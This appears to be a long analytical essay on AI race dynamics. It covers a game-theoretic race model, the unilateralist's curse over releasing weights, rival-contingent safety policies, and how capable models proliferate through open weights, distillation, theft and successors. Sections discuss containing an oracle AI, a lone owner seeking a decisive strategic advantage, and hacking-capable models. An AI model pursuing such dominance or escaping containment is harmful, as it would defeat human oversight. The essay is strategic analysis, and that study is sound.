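A rival can get a system first only if it is able and willing to build it and is close behind. A company that leads by 18 months can spend six of them on safety and still be first, but one that leads by two weeks can't. Vinge's claim is therefore strongest in a close race. Even there, it shows only that one developer's restraint won't keep the system from existing. A few months' delay may still be useful, as it was for the engineers who repaired software before Fable came out.

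People have sometimes given up a competitive advantage together. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that in mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. This is a weak counterexample to the most sweeping version of Vinge's claim, because the pause lasted less than a year and the scientists weren't giving up billions in revenue.

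### What safety costs in ability

Some kinds of safety make a product better. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, a commenter suggested that developers will want their systems to be safe in at least some respects, because otherwise the systems won't work well in the real world. A programming assistant that sometimes deletes users' files will lose customers to a more reliable one.

Other safeguards have drawbacks, but these are not always large. Fable's classifiers, for example, affected so few sessions that most customers lost little. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had been able to introduce its current level of safeguards unilaterally, at a reasonable cost to the company. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

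Anthropic doubted that it could do the same at higher levels. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If a company had to meet that standard before training its next model, it might have to stop for years.

So safety does seem to require steeply greater sacrifices as the standard rises, which supports Vinge's view in the case of the strictest rules. But the RAND example is about protecting a model from theft, while Vinge was writing about rules built into the system's mind. Vinge didn't estimate how much ability a system would lose under such rules.

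### A model of the race

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom) studied how to control a single oracle. A year later, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In the model, *n* teams race to build an AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the winner's safety level alone determines the risk of disaster.

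The number *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that skips every precaution gains one point. If *µ* is 10, one point rarely changes who wins, but if *µ* is 0.1, it nearly always does.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

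Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. Consider two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, and that both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing the race is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which reduces the gain by 0.005. The team still comes out ahead, so both teams cut, and they keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the reduction are both 0.005.

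At that point, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams had kept complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no disaster.

With five teams, a cut of 0.01 still adds about one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But each team now expects to win only a fifth of the time, so the extra danger costs it just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses

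*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

Lower enmity helps because a team has less to gain by beating its rivals. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5, two teams in this position keep complete safety, but five teams still cut their safety level to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Information has a less obvious effect. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

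| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose its capability is 0.7, its rival's is 0.4, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the rival could win by dropping all its precautions. Two teams' capabilities differ by a third on average, so the average safety level is a third and the chance of disaster is 67%. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety the most, and sometimes all the teams are weak.

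This also means that adding teams, which usually increases the danger, can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. The winner among many teams is then rarely weak. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. They also suggest keeping capabilities secret in some cases, but note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

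Nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. Full enmity also seems too pessimistic an assumption for most companies, since few executives would consider losing to a competitor as bad as a catastrophe that could kill them. But the model omits races between enemies who would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory.

The model also ends the race when one team wins. In reality, the second and third companies launch their own systems months later, and each launch adds risk, so the model may understate the total risk. It may overstate the pressure to cut corners, because it leaves out regulators, courts that award damages, and customers who want reliable products. A commenter on *AI arms race* suggested adding a regulator to the model. Armstrong and colleagues mention other refinements, such as letting enmity vary between teams or letting teams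 adjust their safety levels over time.

### The most optimistic owner decides

In the race model, each team knows exactly how dangerous its project is. Real owners disagree about the danger, and that disagreement alone can lead to a harmful release, even if nobody is racing and everybody means well. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic actor determines whether the step is taken.

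One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, the country had almost none, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five companies have similar models, and publishing the weights of any one of them would make the world worse off by one unit. Each company estimates the effect of publishing, with a normally distributed random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A company publishes if its estimate is above zero, so it must overestimate the true value of −1 by more than one unit. Each company has about a 16% chance of doing so.

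A single company would therefore make the right decision 84% of the time. But all five would do so only about 42% of the time (0.84^5), so the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. With ten companies, it is 82%. In general, if each of *N* companies has a chance *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

None of these companies is reckless, and their estimates are right on average. But the highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to be too high.

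Competition makes this worse. Suppose each company also expects a private benefit worth half a unit, and so publishes whenever it estimates the harm to the world at less than that. One company then publishes 31% of the time, and at least one of five publishes 84% of the time. The half unit is invented, but the example shows that a modest financial motive can greatly increase the risk when several companies each have one.

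The curse applies most directly to open-weight models, because a single company's decision to publish is enough to give everyone the model.

### Deferring to the group

The five companies could pool their evidence. If their estimates are equally good and independent, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the companies would publish about 1.3% of the time instead of 58%. If they couldn't agree on an estimate but accepted a majority vote, they would publish about 3% of the time. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, which Bostrom and colleagues consider, would lower the chance back to 16%.

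A company that can't talk to the others can still correct for the curse. Before publishing, it can estimate how good the release is likely to be, assuming every other company has decided against it. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of possible releases follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and each of four actors should publish only if its own estimate is above 1. When the true value is −1, this rule cuts the chance that any of them publishes from about 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to their paper, also rejects the idea that the curse affects all actors however they reason.

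Deferring to the majority would rarely block a good release in this example. If release would improve the world by one unit, a majority of the five companies would approve it about 97% of the time.

These results depend on the companies making independent errors. If all five rely on the same flawed research and make the same error, they act like a single company and publish 16% of the time, and a vote or an average can't lower that rate.

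A vote among the leading developers would leave out many of the most worried people, because someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take a step only because they judged it harmful and never developed the means. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because if each country decides for itself, the country that views the release most favourably can permit it.

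*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of the argument, emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour deference. Many valuable advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. But they add that people may remember successful defiance better than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

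The historical objection is a good reason not to require a vote before every controversial act, but it is weaker when a mistake would be very large and irreversible. Publishing a model could be such a mistake because nobody can recall the model afterwards, whereas Ellsberg's critics could still argue with him after he acted.

### The only oracle in the world

A rival's release can also make a perfectly contained oracle irrelevant. In an online discussion, Sotala complained that the literature on oracles studies whether containment would work and ignores this possibility. Sotala had looked through four works on containment, including those by Chalmers and by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and found none that discussed it. These works could leave readers thinking that successful containment would be enough.

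Another participant replied that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already understood the problem. In their view, humanity would not survive if several organisations had an oracle for long, and the real question was whether someone with the only oracle for about six months could use it to save the world. This would require a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The participant suggested that researchers avoided saying this publicly because it would sound as if they were asking to run everything.

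A claim about researchers' private beliefs is hard to check, as the participant conceded, but this one has some support because Armstrong and Bostrom published the race model a year after their work on oracles. Sotala's complaint may also be slightly unfair to Chalmers, who expected somebody to build an unconfined system eventually. But someone who read only the work on oracles could easily miss the problem, and Sotala found it all the more frustrating that such an obvious point had not reached the public debate.

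If the reply is right, an oracle's value depends on how long its owner stays ahead as well as on how strong the box is. A six-month lead is not an absurd assumption, given how long Anthropic expected other companies to take to match Mythos. But Anthropic used its lead to help repair software, which doesn't stop rivals from building the same thing. An owner who wanted to stop them would have to act on the oracle's advice and need it to work quickly, which would mean giving up much of the caution the box was meant to provide.

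### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have made their own safety rules depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI now said it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

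OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Its reason is that the rival's release would already have raised the danger to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it.

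This reasoning can be sound for one company but fail when a whole industry follows it. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Each can argue that its release makes little difference, but together they add about ten points. OpenAI's conditions prevent it from starting a decline in standards, because it can lower its own only after another company has done so. It must also keep its standards higher than that company's, though it can narrow the gap.

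Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that the "race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that competition drove the company's decisions. Others welcomed the update for its clearer risk categories and OpenAI's willingness to publish it.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 it had said that it would pause training or delay a launch if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the original policy made an exception for extreme emergencies. A later version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

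Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause but kept the existing safeguards. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

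The first of these promises resembles the race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic would decide what to do if that happened. By the end of May, it had published three more revisions of the policy, according to its list of versions.

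### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

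Rivalry was only one of the reasons. Anthropic had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, which would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, Anthropic reached a point where it could no longer show that its models' biological risk was low, but couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new policy at Anthropic, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old promise, he wrote, had put enormous pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have harmed the company greatly and brought little public benefit. He didn't think the pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements, but he had felt it. This is a weakness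 of any policy in which a company runs the test and also suffers for failing it. Outside testers could relieve some of the pressure while keeping the promise.

Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He said that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a selfish player would do the same in a single round of the game, so his observation is consistent with the comparison. It does count against the hope that one company's restraint would persuade the others to join in. He didn't name the companies, so the claim is hard for outsiders to test.

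Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise that people had relied on. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, critics objected that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large revisions, and that his earlier writing on such policies had discussed exceptions for when rivals were careless.

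Habryka nevertheless thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. thezvi agreed that it was better to admit this openly than to break the promise quietly later, but expected the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, which would add to the carelessness Anthropic feared in its rivals. davidad, whom thezvi also quotes, defended the change, arguing that voluntary slowdowns could no longer plausibly lead to an agreement among many developers.

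Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred that it admit this rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep. But they noted that an actual pause would have been a more credible warning than a published risk report can be. They also argued that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

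Karnofsky didn't believe that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. thezvi promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that substantially hurt the company. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model shows that a company can slow down somewhat without waiting for its rivals. But a six-week delay uses up only part of a lead of several months, and it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a competitor were two weeks behind.

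## How one capable system becomes many

What a developer can do with a lead depends on how soon others reach the same ability. The last step of the argument is that others usually catch up within months, so one capable system soon becomes one of many. Whether that is true depends partly on what we count.

### Instances, models and owners

"Many systems" can mean many running instances, many distinct models, or many organisations that each control a system. If a company runs a million instances of a single model, there are a million systems by the first count but only one by the other two. If the company then publishes the weights, and 1,000 other firms each download them and run ten instances, the number of instances rises by only 10,000 and there is still one model, but the number of organisations in control rises from one to 1,001. If a laboratory keeps 20 different models on its own machines,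 one organisation controls them all.

The number of instances determines how much work the systems can do at once, and how much damage. The number of models affects how widely a flaw spreads, because all instances running on the same weights share it. The number of owners matters most for containment, because any one of them could let a system escape or publish its weights.

It can be unclear how many AI systems there are. Sotala, in *AI risk model*, asks how anyone could tell several AIs that share all their information from one AI with many parts, and suggests that the difference may be a matter of degree. Models can be hard to count too. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and later disclosed that it had built it on Moonshot AI's model Kimi. Whether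 Kimi and Composer 2 are one model or two depends on how much Anysphere's training changed the weights.

### The arithmetic of copying

Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can then run a great many copies.

Let *N* be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the weights, and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. A finished model that is writing text needs only the first part, about 2*N* operations per token. If the computers needed a time *T* to train the model, then in the same time they can produce

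6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

The size of the model doesn't affect how many copies its developer can run on the computers that trained it, because a bigger model takes more computing power to run but also needed more computers to train in the same time.

Suppose *D* is 20 trillion tokens and *T* is 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The computers can then produce 60 trillion tokens in that time, or 7.7 million a second. If each instance writes 50 tokens a second, the computers can run about 150,000 instances. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, so each instance would write about 15 times as fast as a person speaks.

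These inputs are realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from 2025. The model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token, so *N* is 22 billion and *D* is about 36 trillion. If the training also took 90 days (the real figure may differ), the same computers could run about 280,000 instances.

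Chips usually do arithmetic less efficiently when they run a model than when they train it, but the formula assumes equal efficiency. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many instances with each fetch, but each instance also needs memory for its own task, and long tasks need a lot. Instances also read tokens, and a programming agent may read far more than it writes. If all this cut efficiency to a tenth, 150,000 instances would become 15,000.

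Epoch AI changed how it measures the world's capacity to run models to account for memory and the links between chips. Its *Our latest work* reports that, by the new measure, capacity for agentic tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So the loss of efficiency seems to be shrinking.

Other changes in practice raise the number. Developers now train fairly small models on enormous amounts of text, because small models are cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in such models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If a developer halves *N* and doubles *D*, training takes the same amount of computation, but the same computers can run twice as many copies. Training now also includes long stages in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The formula leaves these out. A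 developer needs more computers to finish them in the same 90 days, and those computers can later run more copies.

A developer can also run instances on computers that weren't used for training. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But most of those computers are already in use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so each instance a company runs for its own purposes may displace one that a customer would pay for.

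Someone who gets the weights without the computers can run far fewer instances. With 1% of the machines that trained the model in the first example, they could run about 1,500. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect power to depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips there are to run them. Even so, 1,500 fast instances could do a great deal of harm or research.

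### A falling price

Computing gets cheaper, and newer models need less of it to reach the same result. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a job that costs $100,000 today would cost about $600 in two years. The paper found no other transformative technology whose price had fallen so fast. The closest was DNA sequencing, which took four times as long to fall in price by the same factor.

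In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The example is far from typical, because the price fell 750-fold, while a 13-fold fall each year would amount to about 45-fold over the same period.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study of what it costs to run language models, cites earlier work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. The rate of decline also slows. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reported that across Epoch AI's five tests, costs fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter after two years. Over a full year, costs would fall 75-fold at the first rate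 and a little under five-fold at the second. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* pointed out that the measurements start only in 2023 and that answering multiple-choice questions is a small part of what AI systems do.

A bigger limitation of these figures, as evidence of how capable systems spread, is that they measure the price of running a model. When OpenAI cuts the price of a closed model, its customers can run more instances, but they don't become owners of the model. Lower running costs help people operate a system of their own only if they already have the weights or can train a similar model.

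In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests. A small model may match a larger one on exam questions and still fail at a task that takes all day, so the lag is probably longer than a year for the abilities that matter most here. Even so, the need for expensive hardware keeps a given ability from ordinary users only for a limited time.

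### How soon others matched Mythos

Once people know that something is possible, they stop wasting time on whether it can be done. Rivals can also see which kind of effort succeeded. Both make a second discovery easier than the first, even when the first team explains nothing.

Anthropic's withheld hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows how short the interval between one capable system and the next can be. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing, made in April 2026 by Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Nobody can train a frontier model in 16 days, so OpenAI must have been close already and would have got there without the announcement. By June, a specialised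 version called GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Open-weight models took longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) published in June, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the result didn't show whether open models would repeat the jumps of April.

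Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed it well below the leading American models. On 41 tasks that involved building attacks on a browser component, the leading models achieved the most serious kind of result on 20 tasks on average, while K3 never did. But K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed that attack before.

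GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). The main result, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, was that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. So anyone could download a model of nearly the same ability less than five months after Anthropic had judged that ability too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months.

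Anthropic sells closed models and stands to gain if people worry about open ones, but others also rated GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August is April, the month of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the gap with a broader index from Epoch AI. If that gap of six to seven months also runs from August, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, which were slightly less capable than Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found a wider gap on long, multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

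In the latest measurement of general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had measured a gap of three months. The gap in general ability can be larger or smaller than the gap in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was six months behind in general ability and four months behind in hacking.

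All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, open models trail the real frontier by about ten months. The gap also changes over time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Four to ten months therefore seems a safe estimate for now, but planning on any single figure would be rash.

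### Who runs the open models

Publishing a model's weights creates owners faster than any other route because the new owners don't have to train anything, and they don't have to tell anyone they have the model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report by their Republican chairs on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report, which followed seven months of document requests, briefings and closed meetings, concluded that such models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of the use was hard to track.

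According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and they have summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash said it had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the developers or signed any commercial agreement with them, so sales figures would be almost no guide to how far the models have spread.

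The companies chose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading closed systems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. It contrasts them with DeepSeek's R1, an open model that caused a stir in January 2025 but that, according to the paper, nobody used for valuable work.

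The two chairs compare the trend to the spread of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone networks. Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast because anyone can adapt it, rename it, and build it into other products. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. The comparison is weaker on data security, because Airbnb's copies run on American machines under Airbnb's control. The committees acknowledged that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The remaining concerns are possible hidden flaws or slanted answers in the weights, and the difficulty of switching models.

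Once thousands of strangers have copies of a model, its developer can neither monitor them nor cut them off, which matters more for containment than the model's country of origin. The House Homeland Security Committee pointed to South Korea, where someone breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

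The committees' main remedy, a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt, would add to the number of such systems. It might reduce dependence on China, but it would release another set of capable weights that no one could recall. Open publication could also become rarer even if Congress does not act. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

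### Distillation

Distillation gives a developer some of the abilities of a rival's model without access to its weights. It saves much of the work of producing good training examples, but the developer still needs a reasonably strong model to start with and the computers to train it. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* explained that distillation can be legitimate. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is over developers who distill someone else's model against the owner's terms.

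American officials say this has happened on a large scale. IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks* quoted a White House memo from April 2026 that described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract abilities from American systems. Letters from the two committees referred to millions of interactions through fraudulent accounts. In their November report, the committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. They add that American firms help by selling training data to Chinese developers, which means some of the transfer is open trade.

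The evidence that these campaigns happened is much stronger than the evidence for how much they contributed. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how good their models would have been without the copied outputs, and the committees had a political interest in a large estimate. The dates also suggest that distillation from Anthropic can't explain everything. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, which had filters against distillation, had been public for less than seven weeks in total. If Z.ai learned to build a strong hacking model from someone else's outputs, it probably relied on other models, or on very few weeks of access to Fable 5.

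Distillation is also limited because a model's outputs reveal only what users asked it to do. A developer that only copies will therefore tend to stay behind the developer it copies from, but a copy that is six months late can still be dangerous.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has the same model, with no loss of quality. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3-235B takes up 235 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the weights of the most advanced systems to other closely held secrets and urge states to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

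There is less public evidence about theft than about the other routes, because a thief has little reason to announce a success and the victim may not know about it. RAND has doubts about stopping the most capable state hackers, and Anthropic decided to delay training partly to improve its security. Experts and at least one developer therefore take the threat seriously, but this doesn't show how often theft has succeeded.

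Theft can also create fewer owners than publication does. A state that steals a model for its own advantage would probably guard it, leaving two owners instead of one. It would need many chips to use the model fully, and chips are much harder to steal than a file. But a criminal or an activist could post the weights online, with the same result as if the developer had published them.

### Successors

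A capable system can help build the next one. This seems to have begun. METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was moving roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI models. People still do much of the work. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

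Adding more copies of the system doesn't speed up research in proportion, because experiments also need chips, and a chip running a copy can't run an experiment at the same time. If a company used all its chips to run 150,000 artificial researchers, none would be left to test their ideas.

This route produces more models but not necessarily more owners. Suppose a leading company is six months ahead of a rival, and help from its own system doubles its speed while the rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has done 24 months of work at the old pace and the rival 12, so the lead has grown from six months to 18. Successors could therefore leave fewer companies at the frontier, even as the leader builds more models. The gap grows less if the rival gets similar help, for example by renting the leader's public model or downloading an open one that is nearly as good.

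### How release speeds the spread

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can collect its outputs, and its owner has to identify who is copying it among millions of customers. Selected partners are easier to monitor, so restricting access to them slows distillation but doesn't rule it out.

Sales also pay for computers. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was nearly 60% of its revenue that quarter. Investors could have covered such a bill for a while, but they are far more willing to fund a new data centre when customers are already paying for the previous one. The new computers then run more copies of the system and train its successors.

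Rivals learn from a release what works and what people will pay for, and they can learn some of this from an announcement alone. According to the news story by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools for defence. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, but its announcement gave Z.ai a target and a sales argument.

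Defenders then ask for access because attackers will have it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relayed complaints from security researchers that OpenAI's limits on its programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They have a point, because in October Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. When attackers can move that fast, a defender who has to wait for permission may lose. But each developer that loosens its limits for this reason gives more people a strong model, including some who are not defenders.

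Withdrawing a model can speed up the spread of others. After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described an opening for Chinese rivals, because the shutdown had raised doubts about whether customers could rely on American AI. A company that has lost access overnight has good reason to prefer a model it can keep on its own disks.

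### If the first system never leaves

Suppose the first developer contains its system perfectly, sells nothing and tells nobody. Outsiders can't distil the model because they never see its outputs, and they can't download its weights because nobody has published them. The system brings in no revenue from customers and gives attackers no help.

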